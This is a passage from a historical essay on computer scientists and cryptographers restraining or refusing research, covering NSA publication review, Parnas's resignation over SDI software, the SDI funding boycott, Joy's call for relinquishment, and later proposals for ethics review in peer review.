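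Michie then asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little support. In 1974, 1975 and 1976 he tried to arrange another meeting, on the Greek island of Spetsai, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants. By then he was looking beyond his own field, and he invited an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He came closest to a Pugwash for computing in 1977, when he raised the subject at a machine intelligence workshop in Leningrad and called for cooperation between East and West.

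There is no sign that anyone at Villa Serbelloni changed a project because of the meeting. Lighthill's report had much more effect on Michie's laboratory, because funders acted on it. But Lighthill had objected to the work mainly because he doubted it would produce useful results.

### Weizenbaum's case for refusing some work

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, told colleagues which applications they should refuse. Michie had chosen one of his papers as background reading for Serbelloni. In that paper, Weizenbaum complained that essays on the dangers of computers usually relied on computer scientists to protect the public. He developed his views in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

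In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automating therapy. In the book he argued that computers should not do certain jobs even if they could do them well. He objected in particular to projects he considered simply wrong, such as putting a computer in a role that requires respect, understanding or love, and to projects that might have irreversible side effects nobody could fully foresee. He thought researchers should take on the second kind only to meet a pressing human need that they could not meet another way. His example was automatic speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was funding. He saw no pressing need for it and expected it to make monitoring phone calls much easier.

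In his review, McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He thought a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people, and he warned that vague but passionate moralising invites abuse by those in power. Michie also defended science as a force for good on balance, and wrote that scientists who shared this belief would "react against Weizenbaum's demagogy".

McCarthy had a point about vagueness. People disagree about which jobs require understanding or love, and a patient with no access to a human therapist might reasonably prefer a program to nothing. The objection is weaker against Weizenbaum's second test, which a researcher or funder could apply to a proposal. But the test would still require them to predict side effects, and Weizenbaum said too little about the possible benefits of speech recognition, such as helping people who cannot use their hands.

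Other researchers went on developing both technologies, and both are now common. Weizenbaum asked individuals to refuse, so each could expect someone else to do the work. The Defense Department wanted speech recognition and was paying for it, so it had no reason to stop. Weizenbaum also mocked his colleagues as the "artificial intelligentsia", which is unlikely to have helped him persuade them. Berg's appeal to biologists, by contrast, came from people who wanted to do the experiments themselves. Powell argues that Weizenbaum and Michie had more in common than their quarrel suggests, since both were socialists who worried about programs that nobody could understand.

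### A method anyone could copy

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own. Until the 1970s it had little competition from university researchers. With the codes then in use, a sender and receiver had to agree on a secret key before they could communicate, which was difficult for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way around this problem called public-key cryptography, which Ralph Merkle also helped to develop. Everyone would have two keys, a public one for encrypting messages to them and a private one for decrypting them.

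Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method in 1977, now called RSA after their initials. Landau explains how it works in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The receiver chooses two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* along with another number, *a*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *a*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. To decrypt the message, the receiver repeats the calculation on that remainder, replacing *a* with a private number, *x*, chosen so that *ax* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

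Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so *n* is 33, and the receiver chooses 3 for *a* and 7 for *x*. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets back 4 as the remainder. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out *x*, but nobody knew how to split the product of two primes of about fifty digits each in a reasonable time.

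Restraint was much harder for cryptographers than it had been for nuclear physicists. A country that read the fission papers still needed uranium and a reactor to use them, but a competent programmer could build a cipher from a description of RSA, so publishing the method was almost the same as releasing a working cipher.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the NSA's fear that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or learn that their existing codes were weak. The agency also feared that researchers might expose methods the United States itself relied on. Some American coding equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing new systems to last until 2030, so a single discovery could do damage for decades.

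### The letter of July 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where cryptographers would speak. He warned that publishing such work without government approval could break the law on arms exports. The rules treated cryptographic devices as weapons and also covered technical information about them, and sharing that information with a foreigner could count as exporting it.

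Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. According to the NSA's declassified internal history, officials were looking hard for a way to stop cryptography from becoming public and had discussed using the export rules, but Meyer acted on his own. A Senate committee also concluded that he wrote the letter on his own initiative.

The letter caused alarm. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's director at the time, Admiral Bobby Inman, reports that Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publishing was legal and promised that the university would defend him. But if a court convicted Hellman, the lawyer added, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". He also advised against letting graduate students present their own papers, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal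 costs. In October, Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks.

On legal advice, Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper from MIT, which about 7,000 people had requested, but he later resumed. Meyer's warning delayed the paper's circulation and kept two students from speaking, but it did not keep any result secret. It also brought newspaper coverage that made the research much better known.

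### Secrecy orders and grants

The government had stronger legal powers over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not explain the order or say how long it would last. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap phone scrambler they had hoped to sell.

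Both cases caused an uproar, and the government withdrew the orders in June and October 1978. The orders were specific and enforceable, but officials could not keep them in place once the public knew about them. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) later investigated invention secrecy and public cryptography together.

The NSA also tried to influence research before it began. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that the agency claimed in 1975 that only it could fund cryptography. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF) found no basis for this claim. In 1977 the NSF agreed to send proposals to the NSA for comment but reserved the right to ignore unexplained objections.

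This arrangement missed the most important project. According to the NSA's history, its reviewers saw Rivest's proposal before the foundation funded the work that led to RSA, but the wording was so general that they "did not spot the threat". The history also says that government cryptologists had discovered the method about five years earlier and still considered it secret, though this secrecy did not stop three academics from rediscovering it.

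In 1980 the foundation told Adleman it could not fund the cryptographic part of his latest proposal. Inman phoned him and offered NSA money instead. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his results, and he protested. The foundation gave him a grant that December, but required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to those terms and negotiated different ones for Rivest's next grant.

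### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman would have preferred a law. One NSA proposal would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without the agency's approval. But the Justice Department had advised in 1978 that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to stop private researchers from publishing. Inman's bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's own history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, urged Congress to clarify the government's role, but Congress passed no such law.

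The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. None of them sought security clearance, so the academics could not check the agency's claims about what publication might damage. They accepted, as a working assumption, that some restrictions might be necessary.

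They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Early in 1981 they recommended a voluntary scheme for a trial period:

1. The NSA would consult professional societies and announce which subjects it wanted to review.
2. Authors would send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
3. The agency would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and would explain them as far as it could.
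4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

The panel gave authors access to people outside the NSA who could see the secret evidence. But Landau points out that the agency did not have to follow the panel's advice either. The agency had told the group that it might still ask Congress for compulsory powers. Researchers could refuse, but they could reasonably expect stricter rules if too many did. The bird flu researchers expected much the same in 2012.

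### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member of the group who voted against the scheme. His experience with the Patent Office may have made him suspicious, but his objections did not depend on it. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes. RSA is evidence for this view, because it is both number theory and a working cipher. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the report to argue for more control.

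He thought that the benefits of public research far outweighed the risks, and that withholding results would damage the whole field. He wrote that the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

Others agreed with much of this. In July 1981 an NSF advisory panel called the scheme unnecessary and unprecedented. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's request without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit their papers for review but did not ask whether they had.

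Some of Davida's fears proved exaggerated. Review of academic papers did not become compulsory, and the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. But he was right that the government would keep looking for ways to control cryptography. In the mid-1990s companies still needed a State Department licence to export most strong encryption products.

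### What 46 reviewed papers can tell us

The accounts of how many authors took part, and for how long, do not agree.

| Source | Use of the scheme | Papers that raised concern |
|---|---|---|
| Wallerstein, in 1982 | About 46 papers | Two, both resolved to everyone's satisfaction |
| Landau, about two years after it began | 35 papers | Two, with "minor changes" suggested |
| Pierce, quoting the journalist James Bamford | "All but officially ignored" | No figure |
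| National Research Council, in 1996 | Still in effect | Only a few requests for changes |
| Corrigan-Gibbs, from Inman's memory | Used for a decade, then "fell apart" | No figure |

Wallerstein estimated that cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year. If his figures are right, authors were probably submitting at least a quarter of the field's work, which is too large a share to fit Bamford's description. But Wallerstein also notes that MIT already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment, so some of the 46 papers might have reached the agency without the scheme.

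The disagreement about when the review ended may be minor, because a voluntary scheme can stay officially open long after most authors have stopped using it. Inman thought it broke down because uses for cryptography had multiplied. By then the field had many more researchers, many of them at companies that wanted to sell encryption.

The NSA flagged only two of the 46 papers, which could be a sign that the review worked. Most papers probably posed no threat, the NSA objected only when it had a serious reason, and the authors accepted its requests. Such a review leaves researchers mostly free to publish and could still catch the few papers that pose a threat.

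The same numbers would appear if the scheme made no difference. An author who expected an objection could choose not to submit the paper for review. Others might have avoided sensitive subjects altogether. That would be a large effect, but it would not appear in the count. The NSA also had a reason to keep quiet about some dangerous papers, since objecting would tell the author that the work was important. Before the scheme existed, researchers had already published the ideas that most alarmed the agency.

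None of these accounts gives the number of papers that the NSA would have wanted to change but never saw before publication. They do suggest that the review's direct effect was small, because even in the two flagged cases the agency asked only for changes that Landau describes as minor.

The NSA itself was not satisfied. According to Wallerstein, it worried most about a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough. Even if review worked for most papers, missing one like that could do most of the damage. The agency also disliked receiving manuscripts at the same time as journals did, because by then other people already had copies. Circulating copies caused a problem in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle that described new ciphers. Xerox agreed, but outside reviewers already had the paper, and John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained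 a copy and posted it online.

Conditions were otherwise quite favourable. Wallerstein points out that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and that the NSA had the expertise to judge their work. Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers had similar advantages in 1940, but it also operated during a war and had the cooperation of the journals. In Pierce's comparison of other voluntary censorship schemes in the United States, newspapers mostly complied during the Second World War, when the government listed fairly narrow types of military information to withhold. A peacetime scheme in the 1950s, which asked businesses not to send unclassified strategic information abroad, was largely ineffective.

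The cryptographers did not have a clear list of subjects to avoid either, so even those who wanted to cooperate had to guess. Before the 1977 letter, Hellman had tried to avoid subjects that would cause trouble for the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which ones. A precise request might have revealed which codes the agency could break.

### Whether publication was the greater danger

Cryptographers and the NSA disagreed about whether publishing cryptography research or keeping it secret would cause harm, whereas Berg and his colleagues had agreed that an escaped bacterium would be bad for everyone. Hellman argued in 1977 that companies and private citizens needed protection because computers were storing and transmitting more of their information. He said that keeping good cryptography secret would leave them exposed to criminals, foreign spies and possibly their own government. Landau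 gives the example of the Soviet grain purchases of 1972 and 1973, when Soviet buyers benefited from eavesdropping on phone calls to and from the US Department of Agriculture.

So it is misleading to count every withheld paper as a gain for public safety. The NSA was trying to protect its ability to read foreign messages, a legitimate aim for an intelligence agency but only one part of national security. Researchers could refuse its requests because they believed publishing was the responsible choice. However, Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer, later criticised his field for paying too little attention to the political effects of its work.

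Technical standards gave the NSA a better way to limit strong encryption. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher developed by IBM that banks and other businesses came to use widely. According to the NSA's history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the secret key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 1/256 as many possibilities as a 64-bit one. The agency also strengthened the cipher against other kinds of attack. It wanted a standard that would protect businesses from most intruders but that a government with enough computing power might still break.

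The NSA had helped set the standard's key length before the dispute over Meyer's letter, although Corrigan-Gibbs presents funding and standards as methods it turned to after failing to control publication. He is right that these methods were more powerful, because a change to the standard affected everyone who bought equipment based on it, not just one paper.

Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that publication had done less damage than he had feared. Strong ciphers became available, but for years few people outside governments wanted them, so foreign communications stayed readable for longer than the agency had expected. He also said that if he had to decide again, he would care more about how soon good encryption could protect companies' secrets, citing the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs.

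Events largely supported Hellman's case for publishing, but he came to regret how he had made the decision. He recalled telling himself during the dispute to forget about what was right, because he would never have a greater effect on society. Years later he watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and he recognised that he had done the same. He still believed he would have published most of his work, but he vowed never to make a decision that way again.

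## Computer scientists against missile defence, and a call for Pugwash in 2000

While cryptographers were still arguing with the NSA over what they could publish, other computer scientists began to object to what the Pentagon wanted to build. In October 1981, researchers at Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) set up an electronic discussion group about nuclear war, according to Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. The group took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1982 and registered as a non-profit organisation in 1983.

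In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) reconstruct the first decade of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility from archives and interviews with seven leading members. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, an early computerised air defence system. The members feared that a computer fault or human mistake could start a nuclear war. They modelled their local chapters on those of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who spoke against nuclear war as medical experts.

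They were less sure what computer experts should say. Lucy Suchman, another founder, often led discussions about whether to call computerised weapons wrong or say only that they would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, preferred technical arguments, and these dominated the early years. In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticised the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme to develop AI for uses such as autonomous vehicles and managing naval battles. They argued that AI systems could behave inappropriately in unforeseen situations, so the military should not rely on them where a mistake could be devastating. Many of their colleagues, including some at PARC, wanted the research money. The programme went on to spend about $1 billion.

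CPSR worked very differently from Pugwash. Anyone who paid dues could join CPSR, whereas Pugwash's committee chose every participant. At its peak in 1988–89, CPSR had 3,100 members in 21 chapters. It published a newsletter and sent speakers around the country with a slide show, while Pugwash kept its discussions private. CPSR was also mostly American, so it could not carry ideas between rival governments, and its early leaders had little access even to their own government. As an educational charity, it at first avoided lobbying for particular laws.

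CPSR's clearest success, a specific change to a computer system, came after it had moved beyond weapons. In 1988 it published a report on the FBI's national crime database, and the FBI dropped a plan to use the database to track people who had not been charged with any crime. CPSR's president later wrote that it had received public credit for the decision. Congress was also examining the plan.

By then CPSR was running out of money. It had relied on dues and foundation grants, and the grants dried up as the Cold War ended. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new and well-funded group campaigning for civil liberties online, helped arrange a $275,000 donation, the largest CPSR ever received, but the money was only for work on that cause. Terry Winograd, a former CPSR president, complained that lawyers were now doing most of this work and that he had no special knowledge to add. CPSR's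 Washington office became an effective lobbying operation, and its director left to run a privacy organisation that CPSR had helped to found in 1994. Membership fell to 1,800 by 1995.

CPSR dissolved in May 2013. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* attributes the closure to the general decline of membership organisations and notes that hundreds of other groups had taken up similar causes. But CPSR had already lost a third of its members between 1989 and 1991, when the threat that had brought them together receded.

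### Why Parnas thought the software could not be trusted

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Under his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit would find and destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Most of the missiles would arrive in about half an hour, so computers would have to run much of the battle.

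David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, joined the official panel on SDI's computing problems in 1985. The pay was $1,000 a day, according to *SDI* (Parnas 1988). He resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, which two journals reprinted in full. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research in general.

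Parnas (1985) begins *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In an amplifier, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can use mathematics to rule out surprises, whereas changing one bit can make a program behave completely differently. Computer chips also work in separate steps, but they contain many copies of small circuits that manufacturers can test exhaustively. Large programs have far more possible states and little repetition, so nobody can test every state.

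Programmers rely on trial and error. They spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and they keep correcting it after release. Parnas described how the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and how debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

SDI would have made this impossible. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war, and the war would end before anyone could fix a fault. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. The attack might also destroy any part of the network, and the surviving computers would still have to meet strict deadlines under a load nobody could predict. The software would be the largest anyone had ever attempted, and it would have to connect weapons and sensors whose own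 designs kept changing.

Parnas did not expect research to solve these problems:

- **Better design methods** reduced errors, but in a Navy project that began in 1977 he had found that they depended on experience with similar systems. Nobody had any experience of a battle like this.
- **AI programs** of the time often followed rules of thumb taken from human experts. No human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.
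- **Automatic programming**, in which a computer writes the program from a description of the task, needed a description that people could trust.
- **Mathematical proof** had worked only for small programs, all well under 500 lines in the cases he had seen. It could show that a program matched its specification, but the specification itself might be wrong.

He concluded that the United States could never be confident that the system would work. He wrote that he "could not do it" even if given the job and unlimited resources, and he did not expect another 20 years of research to change that.

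Some colleagues had told Parnas privately that they agreed with him but wanted the programme to continue because it might fund good research. He questioned whether that was honest and argued that it was also a poor way to fund research, because the officials in charge could not judge what they were buying. He added that nobody on the panel had built battle-management software and that every member stood to profit if the programme continued.

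### The panel's answer

The remaining members, who called themselves the Eastport Study Group, issued their report, *Summer Study 1985*, in December 1985. They conceded much of Parnas's case, accepting that a full-scale test would never be possible and that there were fairly rigid limits to how complex and reliable software could be. They also criticised the contractors for designing the weapons first and leaving the software for later. But they thought engineers could develop the necessary technology within several years if they designed the whole system around the software.

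The panel proposed making the parts less dependent on one another. Satellites would work in small groups that could fight without constant instructions from a central computer. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel estimated that tight coordination to prevent this would improve performance by only about 20 per cent in certain cases. Without that coordination, engineers could test a small part and infer how the whole system would perform.

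The panel compared this with testing offensive missiles. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many would succeed in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another to fail. But if every group of satellites runs the same program, a single error can disable them all at once. The panel therefore recommended several different designs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in 1986 that casts doubt on how much this would help. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-interception problem, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

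Parnas and the panel also judged the system against different goals. Parnas asked whether the country could rely on the shield Reagan had promised instead of nuclear deterrence. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. A defence that might fail could still do that, because the planners could not count on it failing. Parnas's argument is therefore very strong against Reagan's original promise but weaker against a more modest system.

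Parnas was not the first to raise the problem. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes his June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular magazine to explain it. But Parnas's resignation brought the argument much more attention, and CPSR circulated his essays. The panel still told the Pentagon that the software was feasible. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned of a significant chance that such a system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used.

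### The pledge to refuse SDI money

In spring 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university scientists and received about 3,000 inquiries. Two young physicists at Cornell, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, responded that June with a petition, which later merged with one from the University of Illinois. According to the American Physical Society, signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They also hoped to persuade the public and Congress to reject the programme. From 2018, technology workers used similar refusals to oppose their employers' military contracts.

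David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that he would not treat SDI as just another source of grants. He thought Congress would take every application as a sign that scientists endorsed the programme, whatever disclaimers applicants attached. MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained that the government was using universities to make SDI look respectable.

By May 1986 about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. They included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). Physics Today reported that majorities had signed in 59 physics departments. A few months later the total had reached nearly 7,000, in more than 110 departments that included computer science and chemistry, according to *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous'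 Program* by Kogut, one of the organisers. In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that received a similar pledge had signed it by November, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

Some scientists who disliked SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, who had helped bring the case against missile defence to Pugwash in 1964, was one of them. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he shared the organisers' concern about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research and pressuring colleagues.

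The signatories clearly committed themselves, but it is hard to tell how much they gave up. At Princeton, where 42 of 56 physicists had signed by October 1985, the organisers warned that some could suffer personal loss, according to *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. James Ionson, SDI's chief scientist, replied that most signatories worked in fields the programme did not need. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a physicist who studied distant galaxies did give up less than one who worked on lasers. There is no count of how many turned down a grant they could have had.

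The effect on research was probably small. The SDI office's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that early in 1986 scientists had sent in 3,000 basic research proposals without being asked, about ten times as many as the office could fund. When one scientist refused, the office had plenty of others to choose from. Gronlund herself admitted that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". The boycott may have lowered the quality of the applicants, but nobody measured this. Most of SDI's money went to defence companies and government laboratories. Some of their scientists also campaigned, and in June 1986 signed *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which expressed serious concerns about SDI but did not commit them to refuse the work.

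Congress let the missile defence budget grow, but more slowly than Reagan wanted. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he wanted $3.7 billion for 1986; the Pentagon got about $2.7 billion. In the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986), the defence secretary defended a request for $4.8 billion for the following year, and Congress granted a little over $3 billion.

The pledge may have made it easier for members of Congress to vote for those cuts, because it showed that opposition was not limited to a few well-known critics. But Congress had already cut SDI's first budget request by about a fifth in 1984, before the pledge existed. It was also under pressure to reduce the federal deficit, and many members worried that SDI would break the ABM Treaty. By Finn and DuPont's account, the programme spent $22 billion over eight years without producing the shield Reagan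 had described. The technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain that failure.

### Joy's proposal to give up some research

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, had written widely used software. Joseph Weizenbaum had asked colleagues in 1976 to refuse certain applications of computers, but Joy went further and proposed giving up whole lines of research.

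Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology. He expected nanotechnology to let people build machines from individual molecules. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but he thought small groups or even individuals would eventually need only knowledge to cause destruction with these new technologies. Their products might also copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread out of control. He expected computers to be about a million times as powerful by 2030, which might be enough for robots that could match and then replace humans. Companies were developing most of these technologies for profit, with much less government control than nuclear weapons had.

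Joy considered building defences instead, and quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had dismissed a national missile shield as nonsense. Joy thought shields against the new technologies would be no more realistic and might be dangerous themselves. He saw "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, as the only realistic choice. He was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons and by the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, although the Soviet Union had secretly violated the biological weapons treaty.

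Joy recognised that checking compliance would be difficult, since inspectors would need access to private companies' secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong ethical code and report violations, and he endorsed Hans Bethe's appeal to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. He was developing more reliable software at the time. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe this work was making the world more dangerous, but he did not name any current project that should stop.

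Joy's remarks on Pugwash fill only a few sentences near the end of the essay. He had raised these issues at two events of the Aspen Institute, which organises policy discussions. He had separately proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences extend its existing work with the Pugwash conferences to cover them, so it is an exaggeration to credit him with a plan for a new Pugwash. He thought Pugwash had started about 15 years too late. Joy does not say who would attend such meetings or what they would try to agree on.

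John Seely Brown, who headed PARC, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied the same year in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They argued that Joy had projected the progress of technology without considering how society would shape it. Genetically modified food had recently seemed unstoppable, for example, until public opposition slowed it down. They doubted that anyone was close to building self-replicating nanomachines, and thought that robots were limited because they lacked the social life through which people learn to speak and reason. They also compared Joy with Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose warnings, in their view, had helped society avoid the futures the two men predicted.

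That comparison partly supports Joy, because a warning can help only if someone gives it and others act on it. Something that copied itself would also be hard to recall, unlike modified food, which shoppers could refuse after it reached the market. Brown and Duguid had a stronger case on timing, because self-replicating nanomachines still do not exist and a ban in 2000 would have had to cover research whose dangers were largely speculative. Their argument about robots has held up less well, since computer programs have learned to converse fluently mostly by training on text.

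There is no sign that the American Academy created a body in response to Joy's proposal. The nearest thing to a set of rules was the guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a group that promoted nanotechnology, published in 2000. They advised against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, but the institute had begun drafting them in 1999, before Joy's essay appeared. In 2003 Congress passed a law that increased funding for nanotechnology and required the federal research programme to consider ethical concerns, including the possibility of AI that exceeds human capacity.

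Joy made a more specific request in October 2005, when he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected in the *New York Times* to publishing the 1918 flu virus's genome. They called for international agreements to keep such information out of public view, but the genome was already in an open database.

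## Ethics checks at conferences and funders, 2015 to 2026

Bill Joy had wanted researchers to give up whole lines of work. From 2018, other computer scientists asked only that authors and grant applicants describe in an impact statement how their work might affect society, and that someone else check the statement.

### Rogaway's lecture

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway had made the complaint behind this request a few years earlier, in a 2015 lecture in Auckland, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*. He began with the press conference at which Bertrand Russell released his manifesto, and asked why so few of his own colleagues behaved like the scientists who had signed it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting communications on an enormous scale. Rogaway considered the surveillance a failure of cryptography, whose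 basic purpose is to let people communicate securely, but he found that most cryptographers didn't think the leaks had anything to do with them.

He doubted that the atomic scientists' example had spread far. American weapons companies had no trouble recruiting engineers during the Cold War, and in nearly 20 years of advising computer science students he had almost never seen one choose a job for its social value. He mainly blamed optimism about technology. Researchers who believe new technology nearly always improves life can feel they have met their obligations by doing good technical work.

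Rogaway supported this with two pieces of evidence. The first compared two famous papers from the early 1980s. One, by David Chaum, showed how to hide who is sending email to whom, and the other, by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, gave encryption a rigorous mathematical basis. Each had about 4,000 citations, but the ten most influential papers citing Chaum had appeared in completely different journals and conferences from the ten citing Goldwasser and Micali, and mostly outside cryptography. Rogaway concluded that his field had pushed private messaging aside. He rejected the explanation that Chaum's work was less mathematical, because other researchers later made it rigorous. But that took more than 20 years, so lack of rigour may explain more than he allows.

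For the second, he went through the papers of the leading American cryptography conference by hand. Among papers that acknowledged external American funding, the share naming the Defense Department rose from under 15 per cent in 2000–2010 to 65 per cent in 2012–2015.

Rogaway advised cryptographers to choose problems for their social value, to work on tools that resist mass surveillance and to think twice before taking military money. Under the voluntary review of the 1980s, a responsible cryptographer was expected to send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Rogaway wanted cryptographers to publish more of the work that the agency would dislike. Apart from his advice on funding, he was asking for different research rather than restraint.

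No one has counted the cryptographers who changed subject or turned down a grant because of the lecture. Rogaway noted that papers inspired by Snowden's leaks were already appearing quickly, so a later increase in them would not show that the lecture had caused it.

### The proposal to change peer review

Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and eleven colleagues in the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), proposed a procedure to address a similar complaint. Their proposal, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2018), compared computer scientists to doctors who write only about a treatment's benefits and never its side effects.

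They asked peer reviewers to insist that every paper and grant proposal consider all reasonable effects on society, good and bad, and support its claims with references. To decide what counted as reasonable, a reviewer could first check whether the news media had widely covered a harm. A paper on automating a common task would have to discuss the people who do that task for a living.

If a paper seemed likely to do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues wanted its authors to describe laws or further research that might reduce the harm. If the harm would still outweigh the good, they wanted reviewers of grant proposals to be very critical, because taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. They thought journals and conferences should still publish such papers, but that universities should count repeatedly choosing harmful projects against a researcher in decisions on jobs and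 promotions.

The proposal was practical because any reviewer could start applying it to the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a treaty or for the rest of the field to agree.

### Whether anyone can predict the effects

Many computer scientists objected that nobody can know how others will use a piece of research. In Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age*, Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student in Sydney, said that "bad guys" can always misuse new technology and that researchers cannot control them. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News wrote that engineers "are not philosophers" and lack the tools for the job.

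Hecht and colleagues had expected the first objection. They replied that authors already make predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that predicting harms is no harder. They also argued that many harms had been easy to foresee, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on drivers' jobs.

Zheng's research on software that recognises the same person in recordings from different cameras is a good example of their point. As Axios noted, a government could use it to follow its citizens, or a mother could use it to find a lost child. Both uses are easy to predict, but it is much harder to say which will matter more. Hecht and colleagues needed reviewers to judge that before treating a grant proposal as harmful on balance. The objection is stronger for a theorem about optimisation, which might be used in almost any program.

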